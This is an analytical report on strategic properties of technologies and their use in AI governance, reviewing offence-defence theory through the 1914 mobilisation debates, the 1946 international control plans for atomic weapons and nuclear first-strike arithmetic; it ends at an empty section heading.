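# Strategic properties of technologies and how they shape AI governance

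## The properties and what they are supposed to predict

A strategic property is a feature of a technology that changes how rivals who might use the technology behave towards each other. Political scientists use such properties to explain why states race to acquire some technologies and agree to limit others. Researchers in AI governance, who study the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, have adopted this approach to work out what sort of rivalry AI is likely to produce.

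During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their long-range missiles but tried and failed to curb anti-satellite weapons. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), trace much of the difference to the technologies. A missile silo looks nothing like a civilian launch site, whereas even a harmless net for clearing debris from orbit closely resembles a weapon for taking down satellites. New START, the last treaty capping the missiles, expired in February 2026 and left the two countries without a bilateral limit for the first time in decades, as Lewis and Stein note in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). The two countries never agreed to ban anti-satellite weapons, and in September 2026 the United States acknowledged that it was operating weapons in orbit, as CNA reported in *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race*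 (2026).

### Why states arm against each other

Scholars of international relations say that states live in anarchy, meaning that no authority above them can make and enforce laws, so each state ultimately relies on its own strength. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that anarchy can leave every state worse off even if all of them want to keep things as they are, because a policy that works well when others cooperate may be disastrous when they do not.

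A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to be safe make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. Some protective measures, such as bars on a house's windows, don't threaten the neighbors. Britain had no such harmless option before the First World War, because it needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a fleet of that size could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies.

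An arms race occurs when states keep responding to each other's arms with more arms. Jervis found the reasoning behind one in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the Persian-Afghan border. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, they would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The memorandum therefore recommended building, without mentioning the option that neither side build.

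The two main ways rivals live with this danger are deterrence and arms control. Deterrence means trying to prevent an attack by threatening retaliation that would outweigh anything the attacker could gain. It requires the ability to retaliate, but not the ability to block the attack. Arms control is an agreement between rivals to limit the weapons they build, deploy or use. It can save money, weaken the incentives for conflict and lower the risk of war. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1922, for example, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, which left Japan able to defend its home waters but unable to beat the American fleet far from them.

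Agreements of this kind need checking, but inspections good enough to catch cheating may also weaken the inspected state by revealing its secrets. This is the transparency-security trade-off, and several of the properties below matter mainly because they make it milder or more severe.

### Seven properties

Much of the vocabulary comes from Allan Dafoe. In his research agenda *AI Governance* (2018), he asked whether new AI capabilities would be defence-biased or destruction-biased, whether they would give first-mover advantages, and how far they would be dual use. He also mentioned transparency as a property that AI might have or lack. In *AI Governance* (2022), the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, he drew on earlier work with Waqar Zaidi to compare AI with nuclear weapons on six points. One is the strategic gradient, which he ties to volatility in power.

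This report draws its seven properties from these two texts and from Vaynman and Volpe. Neither of the two texts presents a list of seven. The selection is not a settled theory. It may be incomplete, and some of the properties overlap.

The offence-defence balance is how much it costs to attack successfully compared with what it costs to defend, for a given goal. Early analyses of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war suggested that anti-tank missiles costing $20,000 could reliably destroy tanks costing half a million, although Jervis, who gives the figures, adds that closer study cast doubt on this. If defence did have that advantage, a state that only wanted to protect itself could do so cheaply. The balance covers two separate questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces, which mostly affects arms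 races. The second is whether it is better to strike or to wait with the forces already in hand, which mostly affects how dangerous a crisis becomes.

Destructiveness is how much harm a technology can do. A technology is destruction-biased when value is easy to destroy but hard to capture. For example, a match is enough to burn down a granary, but burning it doesn't give the arsonist the grain.

Dafoe's research agenda distinguishes two forms of first-mover advantage in a footnote. A state or firm may gain from being first to develop a capability, as a messaging service does when everyone's friends have joined it before a competitor opens. It may also gain from attacking first, which is called first-strike advantage. Missiles standing in the open create this advantage because an enemy strike would destroy any that their owner had not yet fired. In the extreme case, a developer's lead is large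 enough to let it dominate all rivals, which is called a decisive strategic advantage.

Power volatility is how fast and how far a technology can change the relative power of rivals. In the nineteenth century, a new railway towards a frontier changed what an army could attack and what it could hold, and governments devoted much diplomacy and spying to each other's construction plans. Volatility can tempt a state into a preventive attack, which it makes now because it expects to be weaker later.

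Observability is how easily a rival can see that someone is building, holding or using a capability. A battleship under construction is hard to hide, but some lethal agents that biologists work with are microscopic.

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe point out that this is true of almost everything to some degree, so the label predicts little, and they replace it with two measures. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military use from the civilian one. Battleships are easy to tell from cargo ships, but many military drones are hard to tell from civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Long-range rockets are used for strategic strikes and space launches and little else. Ships have many military and civilian uses, so an inspector counting battleships in a shipyard would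 also see a lot of unrelated work. Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to have the best prospects when distinguishability is high and integration is low. They call the opposite combination, low distinguishability and high integration, a "dead zone".

The strategic gradient is how much strategic value each further advance or unit adds. It is steep if further advances keep adding a lot of value and flat if they add little or none. A household gains a lot from its first smoke alarm and almost nothing from its fifth, while a racing team gains from every tenth of a second it cuts from its lap time. Dafoe argues in his handbook chapter that the gradient for nuclear weapons became flat once a state was sure it could retaliate, and that the gradient for AI may stay steep.

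### Jervis's four worlds

Long before anyone applied these ideas to AI, Jervis had combined two variables into a small theory of when states can live together. One is the offence-defence balance. The other is whether observers can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. (This is a different test from distinguishability as Vaynman and Volpe use it, which concerns military and civilian uses.)

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
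|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offensive arms from defensive ones** | "Doubly dangerous". States that only want to keep what they have buy the same arms as aggressors and behave like them. Arms races are likely, and crises turn into wars because it pays to strike first. | A security dilemma, but a weaker one. New arms add more to their owner's safety than they take from others, so rivals can all be fairly secure and can afford to react slowly. |
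| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states buy defensive arms and watch for warning signs. If the offence is strong enough, even they may strike first. | "Doubly stable". Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms, and an aggressor gives itself away by buying them. |

Jervis thought that most periods of history come closest to the top right-hand world, where attacking is harder than defending but preparations for the two are hard to tell apart. The armies and mobile guns that support a fortress, for example, can also support an invasion. No case completely fits the top left-hand world, where attacking is easier than defending and preparations are also hard to tell apart, though Europe before 1914 resembles it.

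The balance between offence and defence can determine whether an arms race dies out or escalates. Suppose that one dollar of defence offsets two dollars of attacking forces, and that each side treats whatever the other adds as a possible threat. If one side adds $100 million, its rival can restore its own safety with $50 million. The first side then responds with $25 million, and so on, with the two sides' combined additions approaching $200 million. If the ratio is reversed, the rival needs $200 million to offset the first $100 million, the first side then needs $400 million, and the race ends only when one side runs out of money or backs down.

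The distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, which defines the table's rows, is shakier than the one that defines its columns. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, held that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Jervis conceded that no simple definition works and that in many cases nobody can judge. One exception came before the United States entered the First World War, when Woodrow Wilson wanted to arm merchant ships only with guns at the back, so that they could not start a fight. But few weapons can be limited to defense so easily, and states that want peace may still want offensive arms, for instance to retake territory lost at the start of a war.

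### What each property is expected to do

The same reasoning applies to all seven properties. In the table below, "racing" means competing to build, deploy or improve a technology, whether or not it is a weapon. "Cooperation" means agreeing on limits. "Restraint" means holding back from use, with or without an agreement.

| Property | What a high value means | Expected effect | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
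| Offence-defence balance | Attack is cheap compared with defence | Racing | Each addition to a rival's forces takes a larger one to offset, and waiting is dangerous |
| Destructiveness | The technology can do enormous harm | Restraint if the victim can retaliate, racing if not | Certain retaliation makes attack pointless; without it, every state has more to fear from being unprepared |
| First-mover advantage | Being first brings a large gain | Racing, and early attack in a crisis | Delay hands the gain to a rival |
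| Power volatility | Relative power can shift fast and far | Racing, and preventive attack | A state that expects to fall behind does better to act now, and promises made today may not survive the shift |
| Observability | Rivals can easily see the capability | Cooperation | Each side can check compliance and need not assume the worst |
| Dual use | Military and civilian uses are hard to separate, and the technology is everywhere | Racing, because limits fail | Checking takes intrusive inspections, which expose other secrets, and limits would hurt the economy |
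| Strategic gradient | Each further advance keeps paying | Racing | No level of capability is enough, so no side has a natural place to stop |

The entry for destructiveness is the weakest because it allows for opposite outcomes. Jervis argued that the easier a state is to destroy, the more reason it has to suspect others, keep a large army and perhaps attack at the slightest provocation. Destructiveness encourages restraint only when states have a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after a surprise attack. A test of the prediction has to establish first whether the victim could have retaliated, because otherwise any outcome would fit.

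Observability helps a treaty when it lets each side count the other's missile submarines. But if each side could also find them at sea, it could sink them in a surprise attack, and neither side could be sure of being able to retaliate. The prediction that observability favors cooperation therefore applies to seeing that weapons exist and how many there are, and much less to seeing where they are.

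For first-mover advantage, Dafoe's handbook chapter roughly estimates how much risk two racers would accept to win a large prize. It models the race as an auction in which both sides pay their bids and only the higher bidder wins, except that the states bid with risk instead of money. Under standard assumptions, each side bids on average one third of the prize's expected value. If V is the gain from winning, L the loss from a nuclear war and p the probability of that war, a state that accepts the risk bids its expected loss, p × L. A bid of one third of the prize therefore means p × L = V/3. If a leader thinks winning would be as good as nuclear war would be bad, V equals L and p is one third. In a related family of models, two rivals together use up half the prize's value competing for it.

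These figures depend entirely on the assumed size of the prize, so they are not a forecast. But they show that rational leaders can accept appalling risks. Dafoe expects real races to go worse than the model, because leaders may be overconfident, care about winning for its own sake, or be unable to see how much risk the other side is taking.

The seven properties in the table are not independent. Dafoe's agenda notes that both forms of first-mover advantage can count as a kind of offence bias, and the handbook chapter treats a steep strategic gradient as a cause of volatility. High scores on three related properties are therefore not three separate reasons to expect a race.

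Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology makes agreement easier or harder, all else being equal. Political choices also matter. Nothing about the missiles changed in February 2026, but New START's limits ended because President Donald Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep respecting them while the two countries negotiated a new framework, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

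### Real and perceived properties

States act on what they believe about a technology, and those beliefs are often wrong. Dafoe's research agenda lists both the actual and the perceived strategic character of future technology as forces that will shape relations between states. Jervis had made a similar point about security in general, arguing that leaders respond to the vulnerability they feel, which depends on how much they will sacrifice for extra safety and how hostile they think the other side is.

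Jervis uses Europe before 1914 to illustrate both the doubly dangerous world and the doubly stable one. Its governments thought attack had a big advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive preparations, so they behaved as if they lived in the doubly dangerous world. But trenches and machine guns favoured the defence so heavily that, if the governments had understood their own weapons, they would have been in the doubly stable world.

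Ignorance can also keep the peace. In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union relied on bombers and missiles that a surprise attack could have destroyed, which gave each a reason to strike first. Jervis judged that the decade would have been more dangerous if their leaders had understood this. Some beliefs are self-fulfilling. A larger nuclear arsenal may add nothing to a country's ability to retaliate, but if both sides believe it gives an advantage, the country that has it will stand firm more often in disputes and the other will give way more often.

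A historian can test the predictions by comparing what governments did with either what a weapon could really do or what those governments thought it could do. In a case like 1914, the two comparisons give opposite results.

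## Land war in 1914: the offence-defence balance and its critics

The First World War is the standard example of what can happen when states think attack has the advantage. Lieber pointed out in *The New History of World War I* (2007) that scholars largely took the idea of the offence-defence balance from this war. The war is therefore a less independent test of the theory than it looks.

In June 1914 an assassin in Sarajevo killed the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. Austria-Hungary decided to punish Serbia, with Germany's backing. Russia supported Serbia, France was Russia's ally, and Britain was close to both. Within six weeks all of them were at war.

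Every major European army had by then adopted plans for attack. Germany's plan, named after General Alfred von Schlieffen, was to beat France within weeks by marching through Belgium, and then turn the whole army on Russia. France's Plan XVII sent troops into Alsace-Lorraine. Germany attacked on 5 August and France two days later. The Germans threw the French back almost at once and came close to Paris, but lost the First Battle of the Marne and dug in along the river Aisne. The western front then stayed fairly static for most of the war.

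Rapid-firing rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had all strengthened defenders by 1914, according to Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*. Soldiers in trenches could fire at attackers crossing open ground, wire held the attackers in the line of fire, and trains brought up reserves faster than the attackers could advance on foot. In the Second Battle of Champagne, in autumn 1915, the French had three times as many men and guns as the Germans facing them and still failed to break through, as Bressler, Trager and Dafoe recount in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. The French suffered one and a half to two times as many casualties as the Germans.

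### From a belief to a war

Before 1914, as Jervis had noted, governments believed the opposite. Van Evera calls this faith in attack the cult of the offensive. Most generals and politicians also expected the next war to be short. Some of the reasoning behind the faith in attack was poor. Ferdinand Foch, later a marshal of France, argued that faster-firing guns help the attacker. In his example, 2,000 men attack 1,000. If everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders, and at ten shots a minute they fire 10,000 more. But the ratio is two to one in both cases, and Foch ignored the fact that only the attackers have to leave cover. Other officers thought that attacking raises morale and that high morale would beat machine guns. Many Germans also expected weaker countries to give in to a strong one instead of uniting against it, which made conquest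 look politically easy.

A small lead in forces can win a lot of territory if attack is strong, but very little if defence is strong. Van Evera argues that governments that believe attack is strong therefore care intensely about small or temporary leads, and he expects five dangers to follow. States try harder to expand, and they gain more by mobilising or striking first. They are more tempted to fight now if they expect to be weaker later. They also take bigger diplomatic risks, such as acting first and leaving rivals to accept the result, and they keep more secrets.

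He finds all five in 1914. The race to mobilise is the best documented. European armies relied on reservists. Mobilisation meant calling these men up and sending them to the frontier by train, and it could multiply an army's strength in two weeks. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, warned his government that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day of delay. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, thought Germany could call up many of its men quietly by sending them personal notices. The Russians also remembered that they had failed to notice when Austria-Hungary mobilised near their border in 1912.

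Russia ordered full mobilisation at 6 p.m. on 30 July and hoped to keep it secret. The next morning the German ambassador brought one of the red posters announcing the mobilisation to the Russian foreign ministry, and at 1 p.m. Germany ordered its own preliminary measures.

Van Evera estimates that a state could gain at most two to four days by preparing in secret and going first, because rivals noticed signs of most hidden preparations within 6 to 18 hours and decided how to respond within a day or two. Leaders on all sides described delays of one to three days as dangerous. The possible gain was therefore about as large as the loss they feared, and Van Evera concludes that the war was pre-emptive "in some modest measure". However, the Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, thought that Germany could safely start mobilising two or three days after Russia because it would still finish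 sooner.

Germany's mobilisation plan included an attack on Liège, a Belgian railway junction surrounded by forts on the army's route into France. The army needed to capture the bridges and tunnels there intact, which meant striking before Belgium could prepare, so German leaders kept the plan secret. British ministers therefore didn't know that German mobilisation would start the war, and they made little effort to stop Russia from mobilising first.

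Fear of future weakness was at least as important. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 percent over four years and was building railways towards Germany. In May 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the foreign secretary that Germany could still match its enemies but would not be able to in two or three years. He proposed a policy aimed at provoking a war soon. This was reasoning for a preventive attack, in which a state attacks because it fears decline over years, rather than a pre-emptive one, in which it fears being attacked within days.

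Van Evera then imagines the same crisis with leaders who understood their weapons. Germany could have let Russia finish its build-up, since German defences would have held anyway. Mobilised armies might have manned their own trenches instead of crossing borders. Nobody can test this counterfactual. Van Evera also admits that there is little direct evidence of what the leaders were thinking, so he has to infer many of their motives from circumstances.

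### Did German leaders know better?

Lieber rejects most of this account. Drawing on newly available sources, he argues that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent, knowing it would almost certainly be long and bloody. In his view, they did not misjudge modern weapons or attack for fear that their enemies would move first, and they had no bold plan for a quick victory.

The evidence on what the generals expected is mixed. Schlieffen thought France would fall within weeks. But German officers disputed this before the war, and his successor, Moltke, came to expect a long war whether or not Schlieffen's plan succeeded, according to 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*. However, Van Evera quotes a Bavarian diplomat who reported during the July crisis that the general staff expected to defeat France in four weeks. Staff officers may have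 disagreed with each other, or sounded more confident to outsiders than they were.

Some of Van Evera's own evidence supports Lieber. In 1910 Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, then in charge of German foreign policy, admitted privately that nobody else would start a war if Germany didn't. Van Evera also thinks German leaders probably preferred a war against France and Russia alone to continued peace, if Austria-Hungary fought beside them and Britain stayed out. A government with those preferences is not simply caught in a security dilemma. Van Evera answers that the German public believed the country was in danger, and that this fear let the elite pursue expansion for whatever reasons it had.

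Moltke's wish to fight before Russia grew stronger is harder to count as evidence for either side. Van Evera argues that it makes sense only if attack is strong, because otherwise a bigger Russian army would still have failed against German defences. But size also matters in a long war of attrition, where the side with more men and factories can outlast the other. A general who expected such a war also had reason to prefer fighting in 1914 to fighting in 1917. If Moltke expected a long war, his case is better evidence for the effects of power volatility than for those of a belief in offence.

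Lebow (2014) raises another objection in *What can international relations theory learn*, arguing that recent historical work challenges several theories of war because it shows leaders exaggerating the constraints on themselves and the freedom of everyone else. When the Kaiser asked whether the army could go east instead of west, Moltke said that was impossible. Russian generals similarly told their ministers that the army could not mobilise against Austria-Hungary alone. Van Evera traces both replies to offensive thinking, because planners who expect a devastating attack see no point in preparing half-measures. He also cites suggestions that the Russian generals overstated the difficulty because they disliked the option and wanted to stop civilians from choosing it.

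The dispute continues. Jack Snyder, whose earlier work on offensive war planning Van Evera had used, replied to Lieber in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber 2008). Lieber's evidence weakens the claim that Germany blundered into war through a technical mistake. His argument is mainly about Germany, so it does less to weaken the claim that belief in the offensive shaped the French and Russian decisions to mobilise.

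### What exactly is the balance?

Scholars mean different things by "attack has the advantage". Jervis asked what it costs to offset a rival's forces and whether it is better to strike or to wait. Other writers look at how easy it is to conquer territory, or at whether the weapons suit attackers. Scholars also disagree about whether to count only technology or also geography and military doctrine (how an army organises and uses its forces). The political scientist Jack Levy argued in 1984 that the concept was too vague to use. A scholar who can choose the definition after seeing how a war went can make almost any war fit the theory.

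Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) gave the most precise reply in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It*, which defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Suppose a country has spent $10 billion on forces guarding a border province. If its neighbour would need forces worth $30 billion to take the whole province, the ratio is 3 and defence has the advantage. If the neighbour wants only a thinly guarded strip and could take it with forces worth $5 billion, the ratio is 0.5 and offence has the advantage. The ratio changes with the attacker's goal, even though the two armies and their weapons are the same in both cases.

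Glaser and Kaufmann think critics have exaggerated how hard the balance is to measure. Their ratio removes much of the vagueness, but it requires estimating the cost of an attack before anyone has tried it. The general staffs of 1914 had spent years on that question and still got it wrong, though Lieber disputes this in the German case.

The choice of definition also changes the verdict on particular weapons, as the railway and the tank show.

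| Definition | Railway | Tank |
|---|---|---|
| The nature of the weapon | Neither offensive nor defensive, since trains carry troops in both directions | Offensive, because it is mobile and its armour protects it as it advances |
| Jervis's two questions | Depends on where the line runs and who owns it | Depends on what it costs to stop one, and on whether tanks that strike first can win before the defender reacts |
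| Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio | Defensive in France in 1914, where it made it cheaper to move reserves to a threatened sector | Depends on the territory at stake and on how well both sides could use their tanks |
| Bressler, Trager and Dafoe's odds of victory with given forces | Defensive if it helps the defender's reserves more than the attacker's supplies | Offensive in separate tank divisions, less so if tanks move at the speed of the infantry |

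In 1940 Germany put nearly all its tanks into ten independent divisions that could race ahead of the infantry, while France spread more of its tanks among slower units. Bressler and colleagues treat this difference in doctrine as part of the balance. Under Glaser and Kaufmann's approach, the balance depends on what both armies could have achieved by using their forces as well as possible, so France's mistake counts as a lack of skill. A scholar using the first approach would judge the 1940 balance more favourable to offence than a scholar using the second, even if they agreed on every fact about the campaign.

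### A model in which the middle is worst

Bressler and colleagues agree that war becomes more likely as attack gains the advantage, but dispute that states always end up worse off. Their model has two identical states. In each period, both receive the same resources and divide them between arms and consumption. Each then sees how heavily the other has armed, and both decide simultaneously whether to attack. If neither attacks, they face the same choices in the next period. If there is a war, the loser disappears for good, and the winner takes everything in dispute and never has to buy arms again.

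A number, m, stands for the balance. If the attacker has arms A and the defender has arms D, the attacker's chance of winning is:

p = mA / (mA + D)

If m is 3, the defender needs three times the attacker's arms for an even chance of winning. If m is 1/3, the attacker needs three times the defender's. With equal arms, the attacker wins 75 percent of the time when m is 3 and 25 percent when m is 1/3. A high m therefore favours offence, whereas a high value of Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio favours defence.

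When m is very low, a small army is enough to deter an attack. As m rises, each state has to buy more arms to deter the other. This leaves less for consumption, so welfare (the present value of what both states can expect to receive) falls. Eventually the states cannot afford armies large enough to deter an attack, and war follows.

If m rises above 1, war becomes less costly, for two reasons. The first is that extra arms make less difference. When m is 1, having 10 percent more arms than the defender raises an attacker's chance of winning from 50 to 52.4 percent. When m is 10, the same advantage raises it only from 90.9 to 91.7 percent. Being the attacker matters much more than having the bigger army, so states spend less on arms.

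The other reason is that wars get shorter. The model treats a war as a series of operations, each with the same cost and a 1/(m + 1) chance of ending in stalemate and leading to another. The expected number of operations is (m + 1)/m, which is 11 when m is 1/10, two when m is 1, and 1.1 when m is 10. One formula in a draft of the paper has this fraction upside down, but the two equations before that formula imply the version given here. Welfare therefore follows a lopsided U as m rises. It is highest when defence has a large advantage, lowest in the middle, where states arm heavily and wars are still long, and partly recovers when attack has a large advantage.

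The recovery assumes that winning is worth the cost. If states would prefer peace to even a guaranteed victory, none of them attacks, whatever the value of m. Bressler and colleagues note that nuclear weapons can have this effect when both sides can retaliate. The recovery also requires either that leaders care more about the present than the future or that wars get shorter as m rises. If neither holds, states spend everything they have on a war for permanent victory, and welfare stays at its lowest level as m rises.

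The assumption that the winner can disarm is more doubtful. The paper's main example is Japan, where rival warlords fought for more than a century until new armies and siege cannon made it possible to conquer and hold large areas. A long and prosperous peace began in 1600. But before that, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had unified the country by 1590, kept his huge army and in 1592 sent it to invade Korea, in a war that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. The model excludes this possibility because it has only two states, so the winner has no other state to attack or fear.

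The model also assumes away the wars Van Evera describes, which start from mutual fear. When attack has the advantage but neither side wants a war, the game has two stable outcomes. Either both sides keep the peace, or both attack because each expects the other to. Bressler and colleagues calculate welfare as if states reach the better outcome, which is reasonable for studying what the balance makes possible.

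Finally, both states in the model know m. Bressler and colleagues read the opening of the war in the west as a simultaneous attack by two countries that each wrongly thought attack had the advantage. Suppose a general staff plans for an m of 3 and the true value is 1/3. It expects the war to last 1.3 operations on average, but the true average is four, and its chance of winning with equal arms is 25 percent instead of 75. Bressler and colleagues urge caution for this reason, and list other invasions that were expected to be quick but became years of attrition, including Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's on Iran in 1980. So although a technology that favours attack might shorten wars, states that wrongly believe they have such a technology can start long ones.

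### One army, different balances

Van Evera later tested the theory well beyond 1914. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), he applied it to Europe and the United States since 1789 and to ancient China, and concluded that it explains a wide range of events. These are case studies, so they depend heavily on his judgement of who had the advantage in each period and what caused each war.

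A statistical test would need a value for the balance between every pair of states in every year, measured without looking at whether they fought. Napoleon's campaigns show how difficult that would be. In 1805 he invaded Austria with 210,000 men and occupied Vienna in just over two months. In 1806 he invaded Prussia with 160,000 and took Berlin in 19 days. Central Europe had good roads and rich farmland, so his troops could live off the land and move fast. Russia was poorer and much larger. For the invasion of 1812 Napoleon raised 685,000 men and spent months preparing supplies, but the Russians retreated, burned what his army needed and refused to surrender even after he took Moscow. Most of his army died, deserted or was captured.

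The weapons had hardly changed in seven years. A dataset with a single score for European warfare in this period would treat Austria and Russia as the same case, so a test based on it could miss a real effect or find a false one.

The balance is still a useful idea for narrow questions, such as what it would cost to take a particular place from a particular defender with forces of a given size. The size matters because the advantage can change as both sides invest more, which is important for software attacks. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, use criteria from Glaser and Kaufmann to assess drones in the defence of Taiwan. They find an advantage for the defender, but only if Taiwan can buy drones cheaply, keep producing them under pressure and adapt its doctrine. This finding is specific to defending Taiwan and does not show that drones favour defence in general.

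Offence-defence theory predicts that states will race and attack early when attackers have the advantage. In 1914 defenders had the advantage, but many European leaders believed that attackers did, so the prediction fits their beliefs rather than the real balance. Even this is uncertain for Germany, whose leaders may have chosen war out of ambition and fear of Russia's growth, without expecting a quick victory.

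## Nuclear weapons: destructiveness, second strikes and the strategic gradient

Governments misjudged the machine gun before 1914, but they understood how destructive the atomic bomb was as soon as they saw what it had done to Hiroshima. They responded with opposing policies. In 1946 the United States offered, on conditions, to hand its bombs to an international body. By 1959 it and the Soviet Union had more than 10,000 warheads between them, and in 1972 they signed a treaty that left most of their own cities undefended. The bomb was hugely destructive throughout, so its destructiveness alone cannot explain these changes. They depended in large part on whether a country could still hit back after a surprise attack.

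### The plan to give up the bomb

Scientists warned of an arms race before anyone had tested a bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr told Churchill and Roosevelt that only international control could prevent one, as Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mainly saw him as a possible security risk.

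The most detailed plan came in March 1946 from a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the design of the bomb, wrote most of it with other consultants. They thought inspectors alone could not stop a determined state from making bombs, so they proposed that a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium mines and refineries and do all work with military applications. States could still run power stations and do peaceful research.

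Two further ideas were meant to make the scheme safer to join. The Authority would spread its plants over several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed. It would also supply only "denatured" fuel, with an isotope added so that it could run a reactor but not explode. This would have separated civilian from military uses in the material itself. But denaturing doesn't work as well as hoped, and other scientists attacked the idea as soon as the plan became public.

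President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present a plan to the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the committee and rewrote its proposal. The original had relied on openness and Soviet cooperation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, but Baruch wanted swift penalties for violators. On 14 June 1946 he told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan five days later.

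| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who does the dangerous work** | The Authority, which also owns all mines and refineries | The Authority, but private firms mine and refine | Nobody may make atomic weapons; a UN committee checks |
| **What happens first** | States share information in stages | The Soviet Union reveals its resources | The United States destroys its bombs within three months |
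| **What happens to violators** | The plan relies on openness to expose them | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with no veto | Each state punishes its own, and the veto stays |

Each side's plan required the other to take the first serious risk. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union could bargain only with American ignorance of its progress towards a bomb and of its uranium and thorium resources. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to disclose this information before the United States decided whether to continue. If the United States had then walked out, it would have kept its bombs and learned which Soviet sites to target. The Soviet plan put the first risk on the United States by requiring it to disarm at the start.

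Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy could have solved this. They see a severe transparency-security trade-off, because inspections thorough enough to rule out a secret Soviet bomb would have opened up the country in a way Stalin thought intolerable. The United States did need this information, since the first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most of its intelligence and military planners.

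Neither government wanted a deal very much. After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed to building a bomb, and he doesn't seem to have feared an arms race. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe, and expected the United States to be the only country with it for years. A joke in wartime Washington mocked the Russians' technical ability.

Baruch also spent much of the negotiation trying to abolish the veto, although critics such as Acheson pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a state broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's permission. In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

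Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons from the episode. The most hopeful is that a radical proposal can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics has just failed badly. But support was fragile as well as broad, because many supporters were cynics who would accept control only on their own terms. Technical experts had great influence but often lacked political skill. Secrecy also did damage, partly because much of the public wrongly believed in a single "atomic secret" that the Soviet Union could steal. Cooperation was risky too, since even discussing control could reveal useful information or weaken a bargaining position. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is one case and that they know much more about the American side than the Soviet one, so they put more weight on how people reasoned than on the outcome.

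Fear of the bomb made control attractive, but it also made each side afraid to give anything up first.

### Why it can pay to strike first

The nuclear arms race started slowly, with the United States holding 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. Some American generals wanted a preventive attack, but an arsenal of that size could not have kept the Soviet army from overrunning much of Europe in response. By the 1960s both countries were putting long-range missiles in underground silos, and the danger of a surprise attack came to depend on how many enemy missiles a single missile could destroy.

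Suppose that each side has 100 missiles in silos, and that a warhead aimed at a silo destroys it 80 percent of the time.

| Warheads per missile | Warheads aimed at each silo | Missiles the attacker fires | Missiles the attacker keeps | Missiles the victim keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 90 | 20 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 80 | about 4 |

Suppose each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. With one warhead per missile, an attacker destroys an average of 0.8 missiles for each one it uses, so every shot worsens its relative position. With ten warheads, the same missile can destroy eight. If the attacker sends two warheads to each silo, the silo's chance of surviving is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. In general, an attacker improves its relative position when the number of warheads per missile multiplied by each warhead's chance of destroying its target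 is greater than one.

In a crisis between two governments with ten-warhead missiles, each knows that if it waits, it may be left with 4 missiles against 80. Each may strike first for that reason alone, even if it would much prefer peace.

The example assumes that the two warheads' failures are independent. If both would miss for the same reason, such as an error in the silo's recorded position, as many as 20 missiles could survive. The victim could also fire its missiles before the attack arrived, but it would have to decide within minutes and might be responding to a false alarm.

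Even a successful attack leaves the victim with about 40 warheads, enough to destroy dozens of cities. The chance that the attack destroys all 100 silos is 0.96 to the power of 100, or about 1.7 percent. But the victim might decide not to retaliate, because if it used its 40 warheads on the attacker's cities, the attacker could answer with 800. Whether the hope of avoiding retaliation could tempt anyone to attack depends on the leaders involved.

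### Hidden submarines and undefended cities

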